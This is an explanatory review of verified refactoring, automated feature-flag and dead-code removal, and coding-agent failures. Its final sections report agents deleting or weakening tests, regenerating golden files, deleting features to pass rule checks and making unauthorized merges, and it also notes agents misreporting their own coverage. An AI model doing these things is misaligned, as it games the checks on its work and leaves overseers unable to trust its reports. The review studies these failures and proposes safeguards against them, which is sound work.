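Refactoring a program can break a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification, even if the program still works, because the proof may depend on how the code is written. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (Mandiga and Li, 2026) measures how often this happens. Its benchmark, RefactorProof, starts from 185 small programs in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A script applies five kinds of refactoring, and Lean then has to prove that the new version gives the same result as the old one for every input. This produced 458 certified variants. Mandiga and Li then reran the old correctness proof, unchanged, on each variant.

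| Refactoring | Certified variants | Benchmark's own proofs that still pass | Models' proofs that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the result in a temporary variable first | 180 | 100% | 100% |
| Move the whole body into a helper function | 178 | 2% | 10–25% |
| Swap operands, such as `a + b` to `b + a` | 50 | 18% | 55–61% |
| Invert a condition and swap its branches | 32 | 67% | 88–100% |
| Move one branch into a helper function | 18 | 18% | 20–25% |

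People wrote the proofs in the third column for the benchmark, and three models trained to write proofs produced those in the last column. Both kinds usually fail after the code moves into a helper. Nearly all the human-written proofs begin by replacing the function's name with its definition. After the refactoring, that definition is just a call to the helper, so the next step of the proof has nothing to apply to.

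A fixed edit to a single name in the proof repaired 51 of the 54 eligible human-written proofs and 58 of the 85 written by models.

If there is a certificate that the original program $C$ and its replacement $C'$ are equivalent, the old correctness proof doesn't have to work on $C'$. Suppose $S(x, C(x))$ states that $C$ gives an acceptable result for input $x$. If $S(x, C(x))$ and $C(x) = C'(x)$ are proved for every $x$, then $S(x, C'(x))$ follows by substitution. RefactorProof deliberately withholds the certificate from the old proof to measure how fragile that proof is, but a team shrinking a verified program could use the certificate.

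For anyone simplifying code, the certificates may be the more useful result. Lean certified nearly every variant produced by four refactorings by trying a fixed list of standard proof steps, without using a language model. The exception was swapping operands, where 50 of 122 attempts succeeded. Almost all the failures were in recursive programs. Proving those equivalent usually takes induction, the counterpart of finding a loop invariant, and the fixed steps rarely produce such a proof.

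The benchmark's programs are very small, and the 46 that came with a human-written proof have a median length of one line. The three models proved only 14% to 16% of all the programs correct in five attempts. None of the five refactorings is meant to shorten code, and two add a function.

### Turning an explanation into facts and rules

Formal derivations are hard to write. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes an easier method that starts from the model's ordinary explanation. A second model call translates the explanation into Datalog, a logic language of facts and rules, and a program then checks whether the required conclusion follows.

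The simplest example is a program that must never pass a nonzero value to a function called `output`. It sets `a` to 0 and `d` to 2, copies `a` into `c`, and passes both `d` and `c` to `output`. The facts are that `a` is zero, `d` is not, `c` is a copy of `a`, and `output` receives `d` and `c`. A rule marks the program as unsafe if `output` receives a nonzero variable, and the checker applies it to `d`.

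On 20 questions about whether two pieces of code were equivalent, the method caught six of eight wrong verdicts. With only eight wrong verdicts, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 93%. On 20 other questions, about uninitialized variables, the method confirmed the model's reasoning in 13.

The check tests whether the conclusion follows from the model's claims, but not whether those claims are true of the code. If the model misread the example and listed `d` as zero, the program would pass. Sistla and colleagues leave checking the claims to future work. In one pair of C++ snippets, the condition calls `has_value()` in one version and `IsEmpty()` in the other. The model declared the snippets equivalent because functions with such names are usually opposites. These two were not, and the model made the same mistake even when given their definitions. It was an early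 Gemini model, so a current one might do better. Wang and colleagues check each claim against the rules of the language, but only for two languages without functions.

### Proving that a program never crashes

The largest machine-checked proofs about ordinary software so far concern security. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed generated inputs to a library and check for crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements and proved the statements with Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean.

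Claude proved that for each of 239 fuzz-test entry points, every input under 64 MB makes the program exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The work took a few weeks, and Claude patched some of the libraries to remove bugs it had found. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the average at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or more than 30 lines per instruction.

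A program that never crashes may still give wrong answers. If a cleanup made an image library return a blank picture for every file, a proof that the library never crashes would still succeed.

An equivalent program keeps the original's crashes, so an equivalence proof alone doesn't show that a program never crashes. But if the original never crashes, an equivalent simplified version never crashes either. Proving that a simplified program never crashes would also catch some false removals, even without an equivalence proof. For example, the proof would fail for the averaging function without its guard, and for many programs from which a debloating tool had deleted a check that prevents a memory error.

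*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) went beyond crashes. It describes how a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of libsignal, the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that an attacker who steals a key can't read earlier messages. This property also concerns only one program, so two versions of libsignal could both have it and still be unable to exchange messages with each other.

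OpenNET also reports that Claude proved the Linux kernel's code for the compression format zlib correct against the format's published standard. This comes closer to equivalence, because any two programs that meet a standard must produce the same output if the standard fixes that output completely. Compression standards usually leave some freedom in how data is compressed, so two programs that meet one may produce different files that both decompress correctly.

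### What remains to trust

A checked proof guarantees only the statement it proves. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that writing specifications has become the bottleneck now that models do much of the proving. Both work at Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of work, but their point is sound. Equivalence proofs have an advantage because the original program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one.

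Somebody still has to choose which results must match. If the end condition $\Phi'$ compares only return values and output, the proof will still succeed after a rewrite deletes the code that wipes a password from memory. If running time matters, the condition must include that too, and none of the proofs above do.

A proof about source code does not by itself establish how the compiled program behaves. Yang and colleagues found compilers deleting code that programmers had written to wipe passwords, so two equivalent source programs may compile to programs of which only one wipes the password. One remedy is a compiler that has been proved correct, such as CompCert, though it guarantees only the behavior that its own definition covers. Another is to prove the statement directly about the machine code, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind did. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work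 on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof of this kind for an entire Linux program on x86 processors. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that machine instructions are presumably simpler to define than a high-level language, and that one definition serves programs in many languages.

Even a machine-checked proof relies on assumptions about the environment in which the program runs. Anthropic's proofs use a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and a single thread. A proof in that setting could not detect the removal of a lock from a multithreaded program, as happened when Blade removed one from `sort`. AlphaProof Code's 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to check themselves.

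Errors in such a layer do occur. The cryptographic library libcrux, parts of which its developers had proved correct, gave wrong results because of a bug in its code for special processor instructions, and the developers' advisory placed the bug in that layer. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the company behind libcrux, objected that the bug's location made no difference to users whose encryption had failed. A week later, Bhargavan (2026) promised in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* more precise documentation of what the company proves, against which specification and under which assumptions. Keles similarly suggests that people name the properties they have verified and avoid calling a whole program verified.

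The proof checker is the smallest of these worries because it is a short program that many people have examined, although Keles notes that researchers now also consider whether a model could exploit a bug in it. Anyone who accepts a proof from an agent should at least check that the agent has not weakened the statement or added an assumption. Mandiga and Li had Lean list every axiom behind each certificate and each surviving proof, and found only Lean's standard ones.

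### Which codebases this reaches now

Equivalence proofs are practical today for small functions whose inputs and outputs are plain data, written in a language with a precise mathematical definition. These include programs in Lean and Dafny, many individual compiler optimizations, and some cryptographic code. Current models can often find the loop invariants, at least in programs of about 20 statements. The security proofs cover entire C libraries in everyday use, but they required a separate statement for each entry point and a very large amount of proof.

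None of these projects proved a large codebase equivalent to a shortened version of itself. A typical business application would be hard to start with because its Python or JavaScript code calls a database, several web services and dozens of packages, and a proof would need a description of each. Many of the faults that debloating tools introduce also involve things missing from the formal models, such as threads, full disks and the layout of the file system.

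A cleanup can still use proofs for part of the code, because only changed functions need them. Unchanged callers of a simplified function need no proof if the new version is equivalent to the old one on every input and has the same side effects. A team could prove equivalence for changed functions that only compute a result, and run the old and new versions side by side for those that touch files or the network. Merging duplicates is a good use of proofs, because attempting the proof would reveal a condition that exists in only one of the copies.

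Proving that a branch is dead code and safe to delete is often harder than proving that a rewrite of it is safe, because the proof for deletion has to cover every caller, as with the guard in the averaging function. If some callers are outside the codebase, as with a public library, no proof about the library alone can show that they never need the branch.

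## Company reports of code removed by agents

Companies delete code every day from large business applications that equivalence proofs can't yet cover. They rely on tests, records of what runs in production, and engineers who review each change. Most published reports of agents removing code are about stale feature flags. Flags suit agents because each has a name, so a text search finds at least the start of the code to delete.

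A company that has built a new checkout page might put both the old and new pages in its program, turn the new one on for 1% of users, and raise the share if nothing goes wrong. Once everyone has the new page, the program still contains the old one and the feature flag that chooses between them. One study of open-source projects found that about a quarter of flags stay for more than eight years. A forgotten flag can turn old code back on by accident, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital.

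Removing a flag is a kind of debloating. Let $P(x, f)$ be the program's result for input $x$ when the flag has value $f$, and let $v$ be the value the flag now has for everyone. The shortened program $P'$ has to satisfy

$$P'(x) = P(x, v)$$

for every $x$, whatever the program did under other values of the flag. A flawless edit based on the wrong $v$ therefore still breaks the program.

### Deleting by fixed rules

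Uber's mobile apps use flags to introduce features gradually and to vary them by region. Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan (2020), in *Introducing Piranha*, present the tool that Uber built to remove the stale ones. Piranha turns source code into a syntax tree, in which an `if` statement, for example, is a node with its condition and branches beneath it. The user supplies the flag's name and final value, and Piranha applies rewriting rules to the tree. Sonar's *It's not a feature, it's a bug* has an example that looks roughly like this in Python:

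```python
def get_layout(color):
    if enabled("new_layout"):
        return new_layout(color)
    log("Fetching the form layout")
    return layout(color)
```

If the flag is permanently on, the condition becomes `True`, and the `if` statement gives way to the contents of its branch. The last two lines now follow a `return` and can never run, so they go too. If nothing else calls `layout`, that function is dead and also goes. What remains is:

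```python
def get_layout(color):
    return new_layout(color)
```

That article is by engineers who developed Piranha at Uber and then moved to Gitar, which offers similar automation. They report that Piranha removed thousands of flags and over half a million lines at Uber.

Other tools look for dead code that isn't marked by a flag. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes SCARF, which analyzes hundreds of millions of lines of code. When it classifies code as provably dead, it sends engineers a change request that includes a readable explanation of the analysis. In five years it deleted more than 100 million lines in over 370,000 change requests, or about 270 lines per request. Reviewers sometimes found that the code was still needed, because SCARF's proofs can be wrong when its analysis misses a way the code is used. Meta used those cases to improve the analysis.

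Even SCARF's total is uncertain. *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) reports in its abstract that SCARF deleted over 104 million lines "in the last year alone", but the blog post from the same year gives about the same number over five years. Both can be right only if SCARF did nearly all its deleting in one year, or if the two figures count different things. The abstract also reports that SCARF removed petabytes of data and can drop database tables without human input. Dropping tables is riskier than deleting code, because a project's version history keeps deleted code but not the contents of its tables.

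Google's Sensenmann project checks the build system's record of which libraries each program uses and proposes deleting any library that no program uses. Norman (2023) reports that the project submitted over 1,000 deletions a week and had removed nearly 5% of all C++ code at Google. Unused programs, such as one written to move data once, are harder to identify. The build record doesn't show whether anyone still runs them, so a tool needs evidence of actual use. Until such a program is deleted, every library it uses also appears to be needed.

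Smaller teams can do this kind of cleanup with ready-made tools. Dorfmeister (2026), in *Dead Code Shouldn't Exist*, describes how Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, removed 28,000 lines from its web interface with Knip. This static tool finds unused files, unused dependencies, and exported functions that no other file uses. Dorfmeister had struggled to fix warnings in one function before discovering that nothing called it. He argues that unused code is also more wasteful now because agents use tokens reading it. Sentry's case shows that static tools can find much of a project's dead code without a language model. Like the Java debloaters, though, they have trouble with code that a program loads by a name it computes while running.

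### Why DoorDash turned to agents

DoorDash, a food delivery company, has over 56,000 feature flags in 623 code repositories, and its developers add about 2,300 a month. In May 2026, 1,659 flags were stale. Chandratre and Datar described the company's system for removing them in *Automating Feature-Flag Cleanup at Scale with a Multi-Agent LLM System* in August 2026, and published a paper, *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, in October.

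They turned to agents because of how DoorDash's programs read flags. The code for a single flag is spread over three files, as in this simplified Kotlin example:

```kotlin
// file 1: the flag's name
const val NEW_MENU = "enable_new_menu"

// file 2: a wrapper that looks up the flag's value
fun useNewMenu(user: String) = client.getBoolean(NEW_MENU, user, false)

// file 3: the decision
if (flags.useNewMenu(user)) showNewMenu() else showOldMenu()
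```

A simple rewriting rule matches an `if` whose condition reads the flag. In file 3, the condition contains neither the flag's name nor the lookup function `getBoolean`. In addition, a framework creates the `flags` object and passes it in while the program runs, which is called dependency injection. Chandratre and Datar conclude that tools that match patterns in syntax trees can't follow these connections.

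That conclusion is probably too strong. A rule could set the wrapper's result to a constant and then search for every call to a function of that name. The evaluation didn't test Piranha on the same flags, so it doesn't show how much rules could have done. The rest of the job is harder to put into rules because some of DoorDash's flags hold text or numbers, some programs pass a flag's value through many functions, and the tests need changes too.

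No tool that reads only source code can reliably find the flag's current value. In the example, `false` is the default written in the code. If DoorDash has since given the new menu to every user, the current value is `true`, but the code doesn't contain that value. A tool that relied on the default would delete the new menu and bring back the old one. The program would still compile, and it would pass the tests once someone had updated them to match.

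DoorDash's agent therefore queries the company's experimentation platform, which stores the live setting of every flag. The agent connects to it through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to outside systems. If a flag is at 0% because the company abandoned the feature, the agent keeps the old behavior. If a rollout stopped at 60%, removing the flag will change the program for some users whatever the value of $v$, so an engineer decides whether to finish the rollout, reverse it or leave the flag alone.

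DoorDash considers a flag stale if nobody has modified it for 90 days, the code still refers to it, nobody has archived or retired it, and it isn't on a list of exceptions. These criteria don't include how many users have the feature. An emergency switch that nobody has touched because nothing has gone wrong can also meet them. Removing such a switch changes nothing for users today, but the team can't turn the feature off the next time it fails. Either the list of exceptions has to include these switches or the engineer has to recognize them.

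### From ticket to pull request

DoorDash's systems file a ticket for each stale flag. A coordinating agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then looks up the flag's live setting, searches the code for references, and writes a report with the proposed value and the affected files. An engineer must confirm the value before any code changes.

The coordinator then starts a separate agent for each flag that runs the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6. Up to four agents work at once in a repository, each in its own working copy of the code. In early trials without separate copies, agents edited the same files at the same time and produced corrupted changes. Separate copies also let an engineer discard a bad attempt by deleting its copy.

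In the example above, the agent would replace the decision in file 3 with a plain call to `showNewMenu()`, then delete the wrapper, the flag's name and, if nothing else used it, `showOldMenu`. Removing even a simple flag can require edits to 3 to 20 files. After making the edits, the agent has to get the project to build and the tests to pass, show that the tests run at least 95% of the changed lines, and satisfy an automatic style checker. If a check fails, it looks for the cause and tries again, within a one-hour limit. It may open a pull request, which goes to the flag's owner, only after every check passes. DoorDash's servers then test the pull request and measure its coverage again, which proved necessary because the agent sometimes miscalculated its own coverage.

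The coverage rule helps catch faults in rewritten code, but a line the agent deleted by mistake, such as the guard in the averaging function, doesn't count as uncovered.

The agent also edits the tests used to check its work. It has to delete tests of how the program behaves with the flag off, because that behavior is being removed. But some tests may turn the flag off only as part of their setup, while checking something both versions need, such as that the checkout page rejects an expired coupon. If the agent deletes that test and accidentally removes the coupon check from the code, the build, the remaining tests and the coverage rule can all still pass. The benchmark SWE Atlas avoids this problem by forbidding agents to edit test files, but flag removal can't work under that restriction.

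A team can separate the two kinds of test before the agent starts by fixing the flag at $v$ in the old program, overriding any test that sets it differently, and running the old tests. The tests that fail depend on the branch the agent will remove. The others should survive the cleanup, unless they mention a deleted function by name. The steps Chandratre and Datar list don't include this check, so at DoorDash the reviewer has to notice if a useful test is missing.

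### Fifty flags

Chandratre and Datar evaluated the 50 flags that the system had processed most recently as of April 14, 2026, all from Kotlin projects. They assigned complexity levels afterwards. "Simple" flags involve one yes-or-no check in one or two files, and "complex" flags involve nested conditions, links across files, values other than yes or no, or major changes to tests.

| Complexity | Flags | Accepted at first attempt | Accepted after revision | Needed an engineer | Average time | Average cost |
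|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 min | $2.69 |
| Medium | 18 | 14 | 3 | 1 | 10.4 min | $3.46 |
| Complex | 26 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 17.7 min | $6.20 |
| All | 50 | 31 | 14 | 5 | 13.8 min | $4.79 |

The system produced a usable pull request for 45 of the 50 flags, or 90%. With so few cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. The most expensive cleanups took about 40 minutes and cost about $19.

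At the average per flag, removing all 1,659 stale flags would take about $8,000 in model fees and 380 hours of computing. DoorDash estimates that a person needs one to two hours per flag, or 1,700 to 3,300 hours for the whole backlog. That estimate is based on experience, not timed measurements. The comparison also leaves out the time engineers spend confirming flag values and reviewing the agent's changes, and this review may take longer than reviewing a colleague's work.

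In all five failures, the program passed the flag's value through a long chain of functions, and the agent missed one or two links. These misses are false retentions, and an engineer could finish the removal. Chandratre and Datar conclude that the system's weakness is completeness rather than correctness.

Their own figures cast some doubt on that. In one passage they attribute six of the 14 revisions to low coverage and the other eight to incomplete removal, but in their breakdown by complexity, only two of those eight involved leftover variables and the other six involved incorrect changes to tests. If the breakdown is right, the bad test edits apparently passed every automatic check, because all six pull requests that failed on DoorDash's servers failed on coverage. Reviewers would then have caught these edits, which are correctness errors.

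Chandratre and Datar observed no bugs or regressions in any of the 50 changes. By the same calculation as for a clean fuzzing run, the true fault rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%, or nearly a hundred faulty removals in the whole backlog. It may be far lower, but 50 flags are too few to establish that. The paper doesn't explain how they looked for regressions or how long they waited for them, so a fault in code that runs once a quarter could easily have escaped notice. Engineers also read each change before it was merged, so the rate reflects the agents and reviewers together.

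DoorDash plans to let the system skip the engineer's confirmation for yes-or-no flags that are on for everyone and also default to on in the code. These are the safest candidates because two sources give the same value. The rule still wouldn't exclude an emergency switch that normally stays on.

Differences between the tasks explain much of the gap between DoorDash's 90% and the best model's 23% on RepoClean. A RepoClean agent has to work out which code doesn't belong, while DoorDash's agent receives the flag's name and value, and a person can send its work back for revision. Ebrahimi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave models the exact lines to delete.

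### Rules and agents together at Uber

Uber's newer system, AutoClean, still uses rules. It combines agents with PolyglotPiranha, a successor to Piranha that handles several programming languages. AutoClean has removed more than 16,000 stale flags and over a million lines of code, according to InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026). That is about 60 lines per flag. The system also repairs changes that fail the company's automatic builds and tests. Each change then goes through an independent validation step, CodeCourt, before the team that owns the code reviews it.

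Combining rules with agents helps because a rule makes the same edit every time without model fees, which lets agents concentrate on what the rules leave behind. The most obvious risk is in the repair step, where an agent that has to make a failing build pass can weaken the failing test instead of fixing the program. An independent validator is a sensible precaution, since an agent's own checks can share its mistake, as Kimi K3's test did in RepoClean.

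AutoClean's 16,000 removals could provide far more evidence about safety than DoorDash's 50 cases. If one removal in a thousand caused a fault, there would be about 16 faults, enough to estimate the rate and study the causes. That estimate would require counts of the proposals that reviewers rejected and of the merged removals that somebody later had to undo, because the totals for flags and lines don't show how many removals caused faults.

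### Prompts for one codebase at Atlassian

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, used its own coding agent, Rovo Dev, to clean up the flags of one service. It sells Rovo Dev, so it has an interest in good results. Given generic instructions, the agent missed important paths through the code and broke tests. Developers found that correcting its work took more effort than removing the flags by hand.

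The team then wrote instructions for that codebase, based on one cleanup that a developer had done by hand. The instructions name the classes that handle flags and explain how to simplify the logic and when to delete a test. In the first run, five of nine pull requests needed no manual changes. After each failure, the engineers told the agent what it had missed and had it revise the instructions. The count then rose to eight of nine. Nine cases are too few to show that the revisions caused the improvement. If both runs used the same nine flags, the second result is also weak evidence of how the agent would handle new flags.

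The later count, 29 of 31 flags removed without intervention, is better evidence. Atlassian counts a removal as successful if the engineers didn't have to change the code, so a removal with a fault that reviewers missed would still count. The team traced the one remaining failure among the nine to a gap in its tests. It also limited the agent to one cleanup at a time because many simultaneous changes conflicted and gave reviewers too much to read.

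In a larger project, two Atlassian developers used Rovo Dev to remove the flags for a new navigation design, which appeared in 15 syntactic forms across 1,400 files. They first had the agent write scripts to make the changes, but gave up because the results needed so much checking and rewriting. They then had the agent edit the code directly, one package at a time, with tests and human review after each batch. Atlassian says the second method found dead code that was only indirectly connected to a flag, which the scripts had missed. This fits the CodeTaste results, where the agent that edited each place separately did better than the one that relied on search-and-replace. Atlassian gives no error figures for the navigation project.

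Relevance AI, which makes a platform for building agents, set a stricter condition for what its agents may remove. *How We Used AI to Clean Up 200+ Feature Flags* (Hagoel, 2026) describes a tool that only considers flags that have been at 0% or 100% for at least 30 days, so no agent sees a flag stuck at 60%. Like DoorDash's system, the tool gives each agent its own working copy, and it opens pull requests as drafts for people to review.

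### What a deleted line is worth

Slopfix, a team of three engineers, charges $10,000 a week to clean up code that other people's AI tools wrote, and its pay depends on how many lines it deletes (James, 2026, *'Slopfix' software team charges $10,000 a week to delete AI-generated code bloat*). The team uses agents itself. It claims it can shrink such codebases by up to 65% (TechRadar, *This software team will charge you $10,000 a week*), and its own example is a program that goes from 100,000 lines to 35,000. The 65% figure is a best case, so customers can't infer a typical reduction from it.

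Paying by the deleted line rewards any deletion, even of error handling, tests or helpful comments. Blade's version of `mkdir` would have earned a large fee, although it lacked most of the lines the program needed. Some useful cleanups also make code longer, as they did in the repositories that agents tidied for Trivedi and Schmitt. Slopfix says it aims for code people can maintain rather than the shortest possible program. A customer with the same aim would do better to pay according to measures closer to maintainability, such as how long later changes take or how many faults follow the cleanup.

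The totals of deleted lines that large companies report are a weak measure of how much simpler their code has become. Removing a million lines of old branches that no user reaches may matter less than removing a few hundred lines that engineers read every week. The total also depends on what a company counts, since deleting one automatically generated file can add thousands of lines to it without saving anyone any reading. The number of feature flags removed is a somewhat better measure, because the strongest argument for removing flags is that each one adds a branch that engineers have to understand during an outage.

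These reports are also a selected group, because companies rarely publish accounts of cleanup projects they abandoned. The engineers who built a system also usually write the report on it. Chandratre and Datar name six other organizations that have described flag removal with language models, including Google, Duolingo and Atlassian, and say that none published a quantitative evaluation. Atlassian did publish success counts, but not costs or what happened after the changes were merged.

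Selection also happens within a single report. DoorDash's agents edit code only for flags whose values an engineer has confirmed, so the 50 may not include ambiguous flags. This is good practice for a cleanup, but it means the 90% applies to flags that a person has already judged ready for removal.

A company could follow up with little work, because version control records most of the data it needs. It could count how many removals engineers reversed within six months, how many incidents they traced to a removal, and how many proposed removals reviewers rejected. It could count the same things for flags that people removed by hand. Without that comparison, even an accurate error rate for the agents wouldn't show whether they make more or fewer mistakes than the engineers they replace.

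## Failures recorded in public repositories and in incidents

Companies choose which cleanups to write about, but GitHub also records the pull requests that maintainers rejected. The AIDev dataset contains 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code). Several of the studies below use parts of this dataset, so their results overlap, and they mostly describe the agents of 2025.

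### What agents change when they refactor

*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 commits that agents made to Java projects. RefactoringMiner, the detection tool used in SWE-Refactor, found at least one refactoring in 5,789 of them. In commits explicitly described as refactoring, the most common operations were renaming a variable (7.6%) and changing a variable's type (6.8%), neither of which shortens a program.

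Only 1.1% of those agent commits were meant to remove duplication, compared with 13.7% in an older study of human developers. The comparison is rough because a language model inferred the purpose of the agent commits from commit messages and pull request titles. The low share still fits the RepoReuse result that agents tend to add duplicates.

The study counts a refactoring as announced if the commit message matches one of 87 patterns. Some of these match any word beginning with "add", "fix" or "chang", so a message such as "Add login page" would qualify. The study's figure of 26.1% for commits in which agents explicitly target refactoring is therefore probably too high. Even with such broad patterns, 36.6% of the refactorings were in commits whose messages matched none of them. Those 1,882 commits contained ten refactorings each on average, compared with about eight in the commits that announced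 them. A reviewer who checks for changed behavior only when a message mentions refactoring will skip many commits that contain refactorings.

After refactorings such as extracting or inlining a method, the median class lost about 15 lines. But Horikawa and colleagues measured only the refactored class, and some of its code may have moved into a new class, so the figure doesn't show that any project shrank. The median number of design flaws did not change.

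*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) studied 438 pull requests that a model had labeled as refactoring. Pylint, which reports likely errors and poor style, gave more warnings after the changes for about 24% of the changed files and fewer for 20%.

Two of the researchers read 100 changes with especially large drops in warnings to find out how the warnings disappeared. The most common operation was deleting code, which made up 42 of the 140 operations they recorded. They call these deletions ambiguous because the code may have been dead or may have been a safeguard that triggered a warning.

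Assertions show the difference. Python's `assert` stops the program if a condition is false, but Python skips assertions when it runs in optimized mode. Bandit, a security checker, therefore warns against relying on them. A programmer can satisfy Bandit and keep the protection:

```python
# original
assert amount > 0

# replacement
if amount <= 0:
    raise ValueError("amount must be positive")
```

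Deleting the `assert` line also satisfies Bandit, but then the code accepts negative amounts. The researchers found 16 deletions and four replacements of this kind. Some of the deleted assertions may have been redundant. The sample consists of extreme cases, so it doesn't show how often agents remove checks in an ordinary cleanup.

### What merging shows about behavior

Maintainers merged 322 of the 438 Python refactoring pull requests, or 73.5%, and closed 84 without merging. They merged 82% of Codex's pull requests but only 51% of those from the other four agents combined. The overall rate is close to the 71.5% that *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports for 33,596 agent pull requests of all kinds. In the 157 projects covered by *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), maintainers accepted 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0% of people's.

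A merge is good evidence that behavior was preserved only if someone checked the behavior first. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of agents' pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents. Maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment, so the share that no person read is probably lower.

Of the 239 merged Python pull requests with usable results from Pylint, an automatic code checker, 129 added at least one new warning. Most new warnings in the study concerned style, such as overlong lines, but 157 reported an undefined variable. Unless the warning is wrong, an undefined variable crashes the program when the line runs.

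Rejection is also a poor measure of broken behavior. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests and found an identifiable failure by the agent in 35.7% of them. Another 31.2% were rejected for process reasons, such as duplicating other work, and 33.1% had no visible reason. In the pull requests Almukhtar and colleagues studied, some maintainers had only wanted to try out an agent.

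Merge rates also vary with who submits the change and where. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared pull requests within the same repositories, using 211,985 changes to the code that sets up servers and networks. Maintainers merged pull requests involving agents less often than people's, by 8.4 percentage points when the agent's involvement was disclosed and by 2.1 points when it wasn't. Maintainers may distrust work labeled as an agent's, or the labeled work may be worse.

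The history of code after it is merged is better evidence of failures. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research showing that developers change agents' merged code less often than people's, but that a larger share of the changes to agents' code are corrections. Fewer changes could mean that the code works or that nobody has looked at it again. Neither of the two refactoring studies counted how many merged changes developers later reverted, and Horikawa and colleagues recommend measuring revert rates in future research. They also note that their data show how often agents perform each refactoring, not whether the agents perform it correctly.

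### Deleted and weakened tests

An agent that deletes or weakens a failing test changes the tests meant to judge the cleanup. This is the main risk in the repair step of Uber's AutoClean.

Deleting a test is sometimes right, as when DoorDash's agents remove tests for a code branch that no longer exists. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study of six Java programs in which people deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the tested code was gone. So not every deleted test is a sign of cheating, and the number of deletions should be compared with a human baseline.

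Milanese and colleagues supply one. They compared 18,375 merged pull requests in which an agent took part with 95,759 that showed no sign of an agent, across 391 Java repositories. For changes of the same size in a typical repository, these shares deleted at least one test:

| Tests concerned | No sign of an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the code that the pull request changes | 4.6% | 3.7% |
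| Other tests, in pull requests that also change the program | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| Tests in pull requests that change only tests | 8.1% | 4.6% |

Agents also modified existing tests less often and added new ones more often. This is reassuring about deletion, but the study covers only merged pull requests, so it misses tampering that reviewers caught and rejected.

Weakened tests are harder to count. Milanese and colleagues looked for the clearest cases, in which a test loses all its assertions (the statements that compare a result with the expected one) and so fails only if the program crashes. Of the tests modified with an agent, 0.79% lost all their assertions, compared with 0.49% of those modified without one. The cases were concentrated in a few projects, and some may be harmless, because a developer can move the assertions into a helper function. Milanese and colleagues conclude that their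 data don't settle whether agents weaken tests more often than people do.

An agent can also weaken a test by replacing its expected answer. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that, of the 472 fixes that touched tests, only three removed any. But most of the test files that Codex changed were regenerated "golden files" in a single project. A golden file stores the output a program should produce, and regenerating it replaces that output with whatever the new version prints. This is reasonable if the output was meant to change, but in a refactoring it discards the original program's output, and the test can then pass even if the new output is wrong.

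*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) checked whether four coding agents follow a project's written rules before their work is merged. Over 504 steps, the agents removed 101 assertion lines from existing test files but never marked a test to be skipped. The agents' versions never passed their own tests while failing the original ones.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some public and some from the research group's own work. In 1.9% of the public sessions, a judge model found a severe case of an agent weakening checks on its work without permission. These cases include unauthorized merges as well as disabled tests, so the rate for tests alone is lower. Almost half of the severe cases came from one user's sessions, which had unusually detailed review rules. The true rate in projects with strict rules could be higher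 than 1.9%, because many sessions had no review to evade and the judge counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone proved it.

An agent can also satisfy a check by deleting the feature that fails it. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave agents 25 pull requests with planted violations of a project's rules. Agents deleted features mostly when the violation was in a file that the pull request had added, since removing the file also removes the violation.

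### Safeguards for the tests

The experiment in *Fixed or Deleted?* includes a check that detects such deletions. With the check on, agents kept the feature and rewrote the code. In an earlier study, deleting a file required a person's approval. An agent working unattended could not get approval, so it had to repair the code. A cleanup agent has to delete things, but a team can still require approval for deletions outside an agreed list.

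Tests need a similar rule. A team can keep a copy of the tests from before the change and run them on the new version. Somebody can then read every old test that fails but that the agent has deleted or changed so that it passes. Some of these will test removed features, and the reader can approve their deletion. This also exposes regenerated golden files, because the old copies still contain the original expected outputs.

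Protecting the old tests doesn't help when a test passes without checking much. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three coding agents repaired failing tests but did worst on passing tests that no longer checked the updated behavior, because the agents were responding to failures.

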